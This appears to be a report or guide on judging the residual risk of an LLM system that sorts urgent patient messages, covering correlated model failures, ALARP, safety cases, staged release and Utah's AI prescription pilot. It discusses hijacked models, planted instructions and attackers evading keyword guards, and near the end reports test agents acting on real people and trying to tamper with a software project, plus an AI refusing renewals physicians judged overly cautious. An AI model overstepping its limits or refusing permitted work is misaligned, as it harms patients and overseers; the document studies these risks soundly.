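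Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The main finding has held up since. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, when about 115 would have been expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting was still worthwhile because it cut the average number of failures per million cases from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, though independent failures would have brought the group's average below one.

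*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira, 2026) reports a similar result on 224 programming problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved only 43% or 44% of the reliability gain expected if the programs failed independently, and less than 30% when a single model wrote every program in the group.

LLMs also make the same mistakes when they answer questions directly. On one leaderboard of 71 models, Kim and colleagues found that two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulated financial markets, where two strong models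 from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. Buying the second model from a different supplier is therefore sensible, but it doesn't make the two models' errors independent.

These studies mostly measure whether models choose the same wrong answer. The hospital's models choose between only two labels, so the hospital needs to know how often both are wrong on the same message. The closest evidence is in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, where Yang (2026) tested safeguards that block dangerous actions by agents, such as deleting a live database. Yang compared a set of 174 fixed rules with several LLM judges on 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked.

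| Pair of safeguards | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and an LLM | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two LLMs | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second LLM missed about half of what the first one missed, while the fixed rules missed about an eighth. Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the safeguards' individual miss rates. For the two LLMs in the table, that is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. Across all his comparisons, two LLMs provided the equivalent of 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, and the rules with one LLM provided 1.8 to 2.1.

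Yang also found that a safeguard's accuracy alone is a poor measure of what it adds. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but the three LLMs beside it would have stopped every additional action it caught. His favourable result for rules is also limited, because they missed 53% of actions from a field they did not cover and were less independent of the LLMs there. A keyword guard written for heart attacks may do equally badly on messages about sepsis.

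If the hospital's second LLM behaved like Yang's, it would leave about 20 of the 40 misses, not one. That is no better than the keyword guard, which is cheaper and easier to inspect. Using both might help, but the group can't assume that the second LLM would catch half of the 20 misses that remain after the guard. It should assume that the second LLM catches none of them until it has measured how many it does catch.

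The residual risk also depends on how the system combines the models' answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote couldn't identify which one. The hospital avoids this problem by letting any "urgent" label take effect, so one correct model is enough to catch an urgent case.

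### Attacks have no stable frequency

Misses caused by honest error happen at a fairly steady rate, so last year's rate is some guide to next year's. But the rate of attacks depends on what attackers want and what they have learned. A hospital might see no attempts for three years and then hundreds in a week after someone posts a working method online. So multiplying a supplier's attack success rate by a guess at the number of attempts gives a figure that looks precise but could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

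Independence also gives no protection against an attacker who studies the whole system. Yang did not test attackers who adapt to the safeguards, and he warns that his results do not apply to them. An attacker who knows the keyword list can avoid those keywords and then attack the model.

Safety engineers use another approach for events whose frequency they cannot estimate. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how nuclear engineers choose a justified worst case, such as the largest credible tsunami, and require the plant to withstand it. Security specialists do the same with a "design basis threat". For an LLM, the natural worst case is that an attacker controls everything the model writes. The group then asks how much harm the attacker could do before someone intervenes.

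In the original version B, if the renewal tool accepted 60 requests an hour and staff checked its log once a day, a hijacked model could renew 1,440 wrong prescriptions before anyone noticed. In the redesign, the model cannot issue any, because a prescriber decides on every request.

The worst attack on the redesigned queue would stop the model from moving anything forward. If the group checks for this with test messages every morning, about six urgent messages would have to wait their turn, minus any that the guard and the nurse catch. The group can reduce that number by lowering the tool's limits or checking more often, and neither requires predicting what attackers will do.

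Choosing the worst case still takes judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that people may disagree about which events are credible, and that a complete list of them may be hard to draw up for AI. The group could reasonably leave out an attacker who controls the model, the guard and the nurse's computer at once, but it should record the omission.

### When the model or the patients change

A test result describes one model with one set of instructions on one group of patients. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) points out that a new model version, an edited prompt or an updated collection of documents can each change the system's behaviour without any visible change to the hospital's own software.

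The model version can change without notice. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested frontier models on rules with exceptions, such as who qualifies for a benefit. Six weeks later, several results did not recur with the same prompts and test software, although no supplier had announced a new version. One of the paper's findings had to be withdrawn. Yang requested one Claude model and found that an older version had answered 50 of his 112 batches. He knew this only because he had recorded which model answered each call. The hospital should also record the model for each call and keep results from different versions separate.

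After a change, the group can't simply add new test results to the old ones, because a newer model may be better overall and still miss messages that its predecessor caught. The group needs to repeat the test of 500 urgent messages, with its limit of ten misses, but that test is fairly imprecise. A version that misses 3% would still pass about 11% of the time, and one that misses exactly 2% would fail about 42% of the time. A larger test would distinguish between them better. If staff use the failures to improve the prompt, they need new messages for the next test, because the old ones now show only that the known mistakes are gone.

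A change in the patients can raise the miss rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose the model misses 1% of urgent messages from patients under 75 and 4% from older patients, who send a third of these messages. Its overall miss rate is 2%. If the group takes over several clinics for older people and their share rises to two thirds, the rate becomes 3%. With 2,000 urgent messages a year, that is 60 misses instead of 40. The guard and the nurse may also do worse on the new patients' messages, so the group would have to measure their catch rates again.

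## Judging whether the residual risk is acceptable

The hospital group now has an estimate of how many urgent messages its system would miss, and someone has to decide whether that number is low enough. Regulators and standards bodies use several tests for this, and these can produce different results for the same system.

The group also needs a figure for present practice. The first screening was based on nurses reaching 100 urgent messages a year too late. Suppose the group has since reread a year's messages and corrected that figure to 60. One in ten of these delays leads to death or lasting harm, and the year's messages come from 100,000 patients. (All the hospital's figures are invented.)

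Version A now has the redesigned queue, the keyword guard and the hourly skim, with the nurse's catch rate set at the less favourable 20%. Version B is the original, in which the model answers and closes messages alone. When version B misses an urgent message, the patient gets a reply telling her to wait and no nurse reads what she wrote, so the table is based on the assumption that one miss in five causes serious harm. Upper bounds are in brackets.

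| | Present practice | Version A | Version B as first drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages missed a year | 60 | 16 (29) | 40 (73) |
| Deaths or lasting harms a year | 6 | 1.6 (2.9) | 8 (15) |
| Yearly risk to an average patient | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 62,500 (1 in 34,000) | 1 in 12,500 (1 in 6,800) |

Version B misses a third fewer messages than the nurses do now but harms more patients, so a group that compared only the number of misses would make the wrong choice.

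### As low as reasonably practicable

In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which sorts risks into three regions. Unacceptable risks are ruled out whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. Broadly acceptable risks are about as small as those that people ignore in daily life. Tolerable risks lie between these two. People accept them in return for some benefit, provided that the organisation responsible keeps them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and reviews them periodically.

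For a risk of death, HSE puts the upper boundary at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. The lower boundary is 1 in a million a year for both groups. HSE describes these figures as guidelines and says the upper limits rarely matter in practice, because most industries keep risks well below them. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

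If every serious harm counts as a death, version A is in the tolerable region even at its upper bound. Version B is tolerable on the best estimate and unacceptable at its upper bound.

Some people can face a much higher risk than the average, so HSE assesses the risk to hypothetical persons, such as the one most exposed. Suppose patients with heart disease face ten times the average risk. Under version A, their risk would be 1 in 6,250, which is over the limit but lower than today's risk of about 1 in 1,700. Rejecting version A for exceeding the limit would therefore leave them in more danger. HSE's limit suits risks that an activity creates, and the hospital did not create the heart disease. The group should change the design instead, by having ordinary software move every message forward if the patient's record lists heart disease.

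For major industrial sites, HSE also regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE warns that this limit may not suit other kinds of risk, but it takes account of many people dying in a single event, which a yearly average does not. A hijacked version B could renew 1,440 wrong prescriptions in a day, and if one in 28 were fatal, more than 50 patients would die. Nobody can show that such an attack would happen less than once in 5,000 years.

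A tolerable risk must still be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the test to a 1949 court case about a coal mine, Edwards v. National Coal Board. The owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a safety measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

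HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* shows how to calculate less obvious cases, using the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. HSE values each death at £1,336,800 and each permanent injury at £207,200, in 2003 prices. Over the plant's 25 years, the expected harm comes to £9,283. HSE considers it unlikely that the company would have to spend more than ten times that to eliminate the risk, so it might have to spend up to about £93,000.

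By this method, version B fails by a wide margin. It would save about 27 hours of nursing a day, worth roughly £300,000 a year at £30 an hour. Version A would prevent 6.4 more serious harms a year than version B. Even if all of these were permanent injuries rather than deaths, preventing them would be worth £1.3 million. The group could argue that nurses would use this time to save lives on the wards, but it would have to show how many.

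Version A also needs more work, because ALARP requires more than an improvement on present practice. Suppose a second nurse could repeat the hourly skim for £60,000 a year and catch four of the 16 remaining misses. That would prevent 0.4 serious harms, a benefit worth £83,000 if the harms were permanent injuries and £535,000 if they were deaths. Both figures exceed the cost, so the group should pay for the second nurse.

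Now suppose another measure costs £2 million a year and prevents one miss. The cost is about 15 times the benefit, even counting the harm as a death. That exceeds the limit, but HSE points out that the inputs to these calculations can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and exceeding the limit by less than that is not a convincing reason to refuse the measure. If the group follows ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, it also can't refuse on the grounds that it lacks the money, because ONR does not consider whether an organisation can afford a measure.

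### Medical devices, the AI Act and NIST

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, sets no numerical limits, so the manufacturer has to choose its own criteria for acceptable risk before it assesses the device. It then reduces each risk, preferably through a safer design, otherwise through protective measures, and lastly through warnings and training. If a residual risk still doesn't meet the criteria and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may consider whether the device's benefits outweigh that risk. Finally, it judges whether all the residual risks together are acceptable.

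The standard's definition of benefit covers people's health, the management of patients' care and public health, so a lower wage bill does not count. Version A's benefit to patients could justify its remaining misses once the group has added the second skim and any other practicable measures. The group would not reach the stage of weighing Version B's benefits, because the redesign shows that Version B's risks can be reduced much further.

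Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies to the provider of a high-risk system, which includes a hospital group that builds one and puts it into service under its own name. The provider must judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable. The article doesn't define "acceptable", but it requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. This seems stricter than ALARP because it doesn't mention cost. A regulator could therefore ask why the provider left out the £2 million measure, even if ALARP might excuse leaving it out.

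The provider must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds it set beforehand, so the group can't run its test of 500 urgent messages and then decide that ten misses are few enough. Each hazard needs its own judgement, so reaching urgent messages sooner would not make version B's risk of wrong prescriptions acceptable.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. An organisation following the *Manage* section of the accompanying playbook decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to proceed with deployment. It weighs the risks against the benefits, considers alternatives that do not use AI, and documents the remaining risks to later buyers and users.

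The question about purpose is useful because version A has two purposes. The redesigned queue would get urgent messages to nurses sooner, but the group has not shown that the drafts save time, so it could keep the queue and drop the drafts. However, NIST sets no limit for acceptable risk, so an organisation that badly wanted version B could follow every step and still approve it.

### What to compare the system with

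The argument for comparing a system with present practice is that people are already being harmed under present practice. If version A would prevent four of the six serious harms each year, then delaying it for another year of tests would leave about four patients to die or be seriously harmed. No one will blame the AI project for those cases, because no AI was involved. On this view, a system that does at least as well as present practice should go ahead, and anyone who delays it should have to account for the harm in the meantime.

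Recent results support this argument. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in Science in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians.

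People often demand much more of machines than of each other. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than those caused by human drivers. If a hospital that misses 60 urgent messages a year applied this ratio, it would reject any system that missed more than 0.6 a year and continue to miss messages at its current rate.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, would rule out some uses however good the average is. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she argues that generative AI should not control, direct, guide or govern any weapon until someone can model and predict its hallucinations. She calls it inherently unreliable and inappropriate where it could cause loss of life. Taken literally, that would also exclude version A.

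An average is useful only if future cases resemble the tested ones. As Khlaaf explains, hardware fails at random, at rates engineers can measure, but software failures are systematic because they come from the design. A 2% miss rate could therefore mean that a model fails almost every time on one kind of message. In war, an enemy would look for that weakness, and every weapon with the same model would share it. Cummings also warns in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* that relying only on simulation to test AI for weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights. Microsoft's cases were simulated too, and the hospital's model has to work from what the patient wrote, without asking questions.

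Cummings's argument is convincing for weapons, where an enemy helps choose the inputs and nobody can take back a shot. It is weaker for version A, because nurses' individual mistakes are unpredictable too, and a message the model misses stays in the queue until a nurse reads it. Version B is more like a weapon, because its outputs take effect before anyone can correct them.

But 60 misses a year is too lenient a baseline for version A, because the group could introduce the keyword guard and the hourly skim without an LLM. If the guard caught half of the 60 and the nurse caught a fifth of the rest, 24 would remain. The guard and the nurse would then account for 36 of the 44 misses that version A avoids on the best estimate. Version A's best estimate of 16 misses is still below 24, but its upper bound of 29 is above it.

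The total also doesn't show who is harmed. Ten of version A's 16 misses might be messages that nurses would have missed anyway, while the other six come from patients whom nurses would have reached in time. The group would then be helping 50 patients a year but harming six others. Most people would probably accept that, but not if the six were always elderly or spoke poor English.

A randomised trial could settle part of the dispute by comparing clinics that use only the guard and the skim with clinics that also use the model. The trial should count harm to patients as well as missed messages, because the later trial of Penda Health's tool found better diagnoses but no clear improvement in patients' recovery. Serious harms are so rare that several hospital groups would have to pool their results.

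The other evidence would come from following several model versions in use. If tests kept predicting the real miss rate, and no shared failure affected more patients than the designers had planned for, there would be little reason to extend Cummings's ban beyond weapons. If new versions kept failing in ways the tests had missed, good average performance would be a weak reason to deploy one.

### Recording the judgement in a safety case

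Bloomfield and Rushby ask four questions about any critical system. The first is what the system is, which for version A includes the whole path from the patient's phone to the nurse's response, the staff rota and the supplier's updates. The second is how good the system has to be. Version A must have fewer than 24 misses a year, with the number as low as reasonably practicable.

They also ask how the stakes should affect development. Trying harder with everyday methods is not enough for a critical system, so the group needs safeguards outside the model, such as the guard. Finally, they ask how much to trust the result, which requires judging both how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment.

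A safety case sets out the answers as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, the author divides the main claim into smaller ones that together guarantee it. Reviewers can attach doubts, called defeaters, to any part of the argument. Before the case is complete, the author must refute each doubt or accept it openly as a residual risk. Part of version A's case might look like this:

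| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system misses fewer than 60 urgent messages a year | The model missed ten of 500 in a test, so the upper bound after the guard and the skim is 29 a year | The archive leaves out urgent messages that nobody recognised | Nurses add messages from patients who soon needed emergency care, and repeat the test |
| The model improves on the guard and the skim alone | Best estimates of 16 and 24 misses | The upper bound of 29 is higher than 24 | Accepted only for a limited first release, which will measure the difference |
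| A shared failure delays about six urgent messages at most | Staff run test messages every morning | An update might affect only one illness, which the test messages do not cover | Accepted, because nurses still read every message |
| Nurses can take over at any time | They work one shift a week without drafts | Managers may move nurses elsewhere | The board sets a minimum number of nurses |

The first row also has a common weak point, which is that it relies on past results to predict future ones. The model missed ten of 500 old messages, but the group wants to know how often it will miss messages next year. The old rate will hold only if the model, the patients and the nurses' attention stay much the same. Bloomfield and Rushby say that AI testing still lacks the theories needed to justify this kind of inference.

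AI companies have begun to write safety cases for their most capable models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise this work for concentrating on the moment of deployment. In their view, much of it argues that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by comparison, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. The paper also describes a template that supported the claim "no risk of novel cyberattack" directly with evidence, without the argument that should connect the two.

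A hospital can't use a supplier's safety case as its own, because the supplier does not know how the queue works or how many nurses are on duty. The group should start its case when it starts designing the queue, record why it rejected other designs, and keep updating the case until it retires the system.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases have bad effects on people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. He has a point, since someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to conclude that it is. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this danger and recommend counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe. Feakins and colleagues are wary of a related idea, the risk case, which was meant to replace the safety case. They say Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it. The hospital could keep its safety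 case and ask a doctor from outside the project to write the best argument against version A.

### Who may accept the risk

Feakins and colleagues describe a risk owner, who decides whether to accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it. The risk owner needs the authority to stop the project and control of the budget to improve it. At the hospital, the risk owner is the chief executive or the board, and the clinical safety lead should be able to veto the release. The organisation remains responsible even if a supplier provides the AI. British law requires employers and other duty-holders to manage workplace risks, including those from AI (HSE, 2026).

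The nurse who clicks "approve" on a draft has not accepted the system's risk, because she can't change the model, the staffing or the number of messages, though she may well get the blame if something goes wrong. The manager whose budget gains from the system shouldn't sign off on the risk alone.

The people who can approve the system are unlikely to be the patients whose messages wait too long. Nobody knows in advance which of the many patients the system will fail. Patients have no budget and no say in the decision, while the hospital gets the savings. A contract can make the supplier pay compensation, but the patient still suffers the harm.

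Bloomfield and Rushby regard tolerability as a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. NIST wants a broad set of interested parties to inform the decision. The hospital could show the figures to a panel of patients, including some with heart disease, and publish its reasons if it overrules the panel. It should also tell all patients how the system works and offer a telephone line that does not use it, because patients haven't meaningfully consented if the message form is their only way to reach a nurse.

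### The decision on the two versions

Version A may go ahead, with five conditions:

1. The guard and the hourly skim start first, without the model, and the group pays for the second skim.
2. Software moves forward every message from a patient with heart disease.
3. Nurses continue to read every message, and the board keeps enough of them to do so when the model is off.
4. The model stays only if it reduces missed messages further than the guard and the skims do without it.
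5. Drafts stay off for any kind of message on which the group has not measured the nurses' catch rate.

The group should reject version B as first designed. The best estimate is that it would harm more patients than current practice, and the group has a much safer alternative at a reasonable cost.

### Refusals that no average can outweigh

Even if a better model cut version B's misses from 40 a year to two, the group should refuse version B, because some objections to it do not depend on the average number of misses.

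The first objection is that the system has no safe state. Once the group had moved its nurses to other wards, nobody would be able to take over when the system failed, and a lower failure rate would only delay that failure. The same objection applies to any process that cannot stop and has no fallback.

Another objection is that staff might never detect an error. No nurse reads the messages that version B closes, so the group would hear of a mistake only if the patient became seriously ill and someone connected her illness with the reply. Without checking the closed messages, the group could not know that the misses had fallen to two. An organisation could address this by having people check a large enough random sample soon enough to act on what they find.

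In some uses, one mistake could also do unlimited harm. Feakins and colleagues say that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe seems to make the risk infinite, and they suggest that the ALARP principle can help. It is hard to see how, because ALARP requires reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and no cost is grossly disproportionate to preventing infinite harm. A ban makes more sense for such uses. A US Senate committee has approved text that would prohibit AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

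HSE considers a ban when nobody can find a control they would trust to work in practice. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine in 1967 because it is a potent carcinogen that easily turns to vapour, which makes exposure very hard to control. But a ban can be narrow. Britain prohibits lead glazes in pottery unless little of the lead can dissolve, and potters have switched to safer glazes. The hospital can likewise bar a model from closing messages or issuing prescriptions but still let it move a message forward.

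## Staged release, monitoring and withdrawal

The hospital group's approval of version A is based on tests with old messages, which can't show how nurses will behave once the model reorders their queue. The approval should therefore cover only a harmless first step. The group should then extend the system to more patients, with less checking, only when it has the evidence agreed for each stage.

### Four stages for version A

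The thresholds in this table are invented. The keyword guard and both hourly skims are running in every clinic before the first stage begins. A late message is an urgent one that a nurse reaches too late.

| Stage | Arrangement | Evidence needed to advance | Result that sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running, six months | The model labels every message, but nobody sees the labels and the queue ignores them | At most 25 misses in about 1,000 urgent messages, and an "urgent" label on at least half of the late ones | A 26th miss, after which the group changes the design and starts again |
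| Small group, three months | Clinics with a tenth of the messages use the model, and a second nurse reads every message within 30 minutes | Nurses open every message within four hours and catch 90 of 100 planted errors, and a shutdown drill succeeds | A software fault that holds up an urgent message, or a failed drill |
| Sampled review, six months | Half of the clinics use the model, and a second nurse rereads a random tenth of the messages it did not move forward | Nurses open urgent messages sooner than in the other half | The eighth late message |
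| Wider use | All clinics use the model, and the sample falls to one message in 20 | The board renews its approval every year | The 14th late message in any six months |

In parallel running, nurses judge the messages as usual, so a wrong label can't hurt anyone. The group later compares the labels with the nurses' judgements and with records of emergency care. A model that truly misses 2% of urgent messages would pass about 89% of the time, and one that misses 4% would pass less than 1% of the time.

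But parallel running can't show whether nurses would hurry through the messages the model leaves in place. The small group can, but it would get only about 50 urgent messages in three months, so even if none were missed, the true miss rate could still be 6%.

For the third stage, the group should choose the clinics at random. With the second skim, it expects about 12 late messages a year if every clinic uses the model, and about 18 if none does. Over six months, that means about three late messages in the half of the clinics that use the model and four or five in the other half, a difference too small to detect. Waiting times for the 500 or so urgent messages in each half are a more sensitive measure. The limit of eight late messages only protects against a system that performs much worse than expected. There is about a 1% chance that it would stop a system that performs as expected, and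 a 98% chance that it would stop one as bad as the hospital's old practice.

### Why the stopping rules come first

A model that misses 3% of urgent messages has about a 20% chance of passing the first stage by luck. If its sponsors can repeat the stage whenever they dislike the result, it has a nearly even chance of passing within three attempts. Sponsors can also explain away almost any single failure, for instance by saying the patient wrote unclearly, but this is harder if they agreed beforehand that such messages would count.

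Written rules also help prevent the group from withdrawing the model too soon. If a patient dies after a missed message, there will be pressure to abandon the model, even though the group expects six more late messages a year without it. The group could decide in advance to pause the model for two working days after such a death, while the clinical safety lead finds out whether the same cause could affect other patients.

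The rules must say who can stop the model and who can restart it. The nurse in charge of a shift should be able to stop it at once without asking a committee. Only the chief executive should be able to restart it, and only if the safety lead agrees.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has published much of the paperwork for a staged release that resembles the prescription part of version B. Doctronic, a health technology company, has an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The system checks pharmacy records, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and either approves the renewal or refers her to a physician.

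The contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has signatures from October 2025 despite the word "draft". It sets out three phases:

1. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. They review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone.
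3. They review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Others describe the phases differently. Medical Economics (2026) reports 250 reviews for each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample. If the 250 patients were instead spread over all 190 drugs, there would be little more than one patient per drug. The final sample could also miss errors. If a fault led to wrong renewals for 20 patients, a 5% sample would have a 36% chance of missing all of them, and a 10% sample would have a 12% chance.

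The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase, without giving a figure.

The system can't start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs. The state AI office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list of drugs it can renew leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. But the memorandum also proposes removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and requiring recent laboratory results for two blood thinners, an antiplatelet drug and a diuretic. The exclusion rule was sensible, but someone still had to check each drug on the list.

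### Who pays if a renewal harms someone

The contract preserves patients' right to sue Doctronic and requires the company to cover claims against the two state offices involved. The state also promises not to discipline physicians just because their names appear on renewals that the AI authorised. But Doctronic's terms of service said that the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May 2026, the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* list the pilot's improvements, including changes to the terms and the removal of one drug.

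A state can't waive federal law, as the law professor Sara Gerke points out in *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), an article about a newer pilot. The US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). This protects Doctronic less than an approval would, because the agency could still decide to intervene.

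### The medical board's objection

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot to be suspended immediately. They had heard about the pilot only after it went live. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a related objection that the AI, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril.

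The state refused the next day, because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. It also said that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch. The AI office later added that many ordinary renewals get little scrutiny, and that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the US. But it conceded that a full medical record helps most with long-term illness, which the pilot targets. It recommended encouraging patients to share their records but not requiring them to, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

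The state's answer is convincing for the first phase if the physicians' reviews are careful. It does not show whether the later phases would be safe, and the board should have seen the plan before launch.

### Results so far

In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the reviewer wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved in 97% of cases, but counting approval by either physician can only raise the figure. The AI did not approve the other 28% of requests, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals overly cautious.

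All of these reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent evaluation. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. It also noted that an outside test had found potential weaknesses under deliberate attack and that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet.

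The pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after launch. The contract was due to end in October 2026, though the state could extend it once by up to a year. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that Utah has meanwhile authorised more clinical pilots, with outside evaluators. One of them, from Nolla Health, issues initial prescriptions for acne creams. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 500 daily, then move to weekly samples. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments.

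An organisation could copy Utah's narrow list of permitted actions, its review before anything takes effect, its monthly reports and its right to cancel at any time. The organisation should add numerical pass marks and independent reviewers from the start.

The pilot doesn't resolve several questions that a hospital would ask. Even if none of the first 250 patients came to harm, the true rate of harm could be above 1%. A high rate of agreement doesn't show how often reviewers catch errors, since automation bias also produces agreement. Patients who choose to use the service may differ from those who don't, and the contract requires no comparison group. The first phase also provides little evidence of how the system performs when pharmacies act on its decisions immediately.

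### What to log and what to watch

For each message, the hospital should record the version of the model and its instructions, everything the model received, its output, and what the guard did. It should also record when the nurse opened the message, her judgement before she saw the label, and her reply. Staff can use this log to find every patient affected by a fault. The model should not be able to change the log. Because the log will contain many medical details, only a few people should be able to read it.

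The planted errors can reveal a falling catch rate. Nurses get two a day, or 14 a week. If they normally catch 90%, they will miss four or more in a week about twice a year by chance. If their catch rate falls to 75%, this will happen in nearly half of all weeks. The group could therefore review workload and staffing after a week with four or more misses, and switch off the drafts if the next week also has four or more.

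Tracking the share of the hospital's urgent messages that come from people over 75 is a separate check for a change in the patients, because the model misses more of this group's urgent messages. The share is now a third. With about 167 urgent messages a month, it will typically vary by about four percentage points by chance, so a rise of ten points is a reasonable trigger for a new test. The overall miss rate would by then have risen from 2% to only about 2.3%, so the group running the system would still have time to act.

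If the share of messages labelled urgent changes, the daily test messages help to find the cause. If the model's answers to the test messages have changed too, the model or its settings are the likelier cause; otherwise, the patients have probably changed.

### Events that reopen the decision

Some events should send the system back to an earlier step even if every measurement looks normal.

| Event | What the hospital does |
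|---|---|
| New model version or edited instructions | Repeats the test on 500 past urgent messages, then runs the new version in parallel for a month, with nurses reading every message on which it disagrees with the old one |
| New tool | Redraws the map, repeats the first screening and returns to the small group |
| New data source | Finds out who can write to it, tests it with planted instructions and returns to parallel running |
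| New clinics or a new group of patients | Runs the model in parallel there first |
| Near miss | Investigates within two working days and searches the log for similar messages |
| Fewer nurses | Repeats the shutdown drill before the cut takes effect |

A near miss here is an urgent message that both the model and the guard missed but a nurse found while skimming the messages. The group expects about eight a year, few enough to investigate each one properly. If three near misses have the same cause, the system should return to the previous release stage.

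Suppliers sometimes withdraw an old version before the new one has passed its tests. The hospital should then work without the model until they are finished.

Small adjustments also call for a new evaluation. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found it overly cautious. That might be an improvement, but the 91% agreement rate describes the system before the change, so the rate should be measured again for the adjusted system.

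### Official advice on containing and stopping agents

The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommends staged deployment. Organisations should give an agent more access and independence in steps, and use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or roll back. They should keep earlier versions so they can return to one that worked, and use software that automatically restricts the agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly. The agencies also want agents to stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, which is useful but does not address mistakes that agents make confidently.

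Formal guidance will eventually replace the NCSC's interim advice of 20 August 2026. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* links the interim advice to a government-backed safety assessment in July, in which researchers found 19 instances, across ten test runs, of agents taking actions that involved real people or organisations. The worst was a failed attempt to tamper with an open-source software project.

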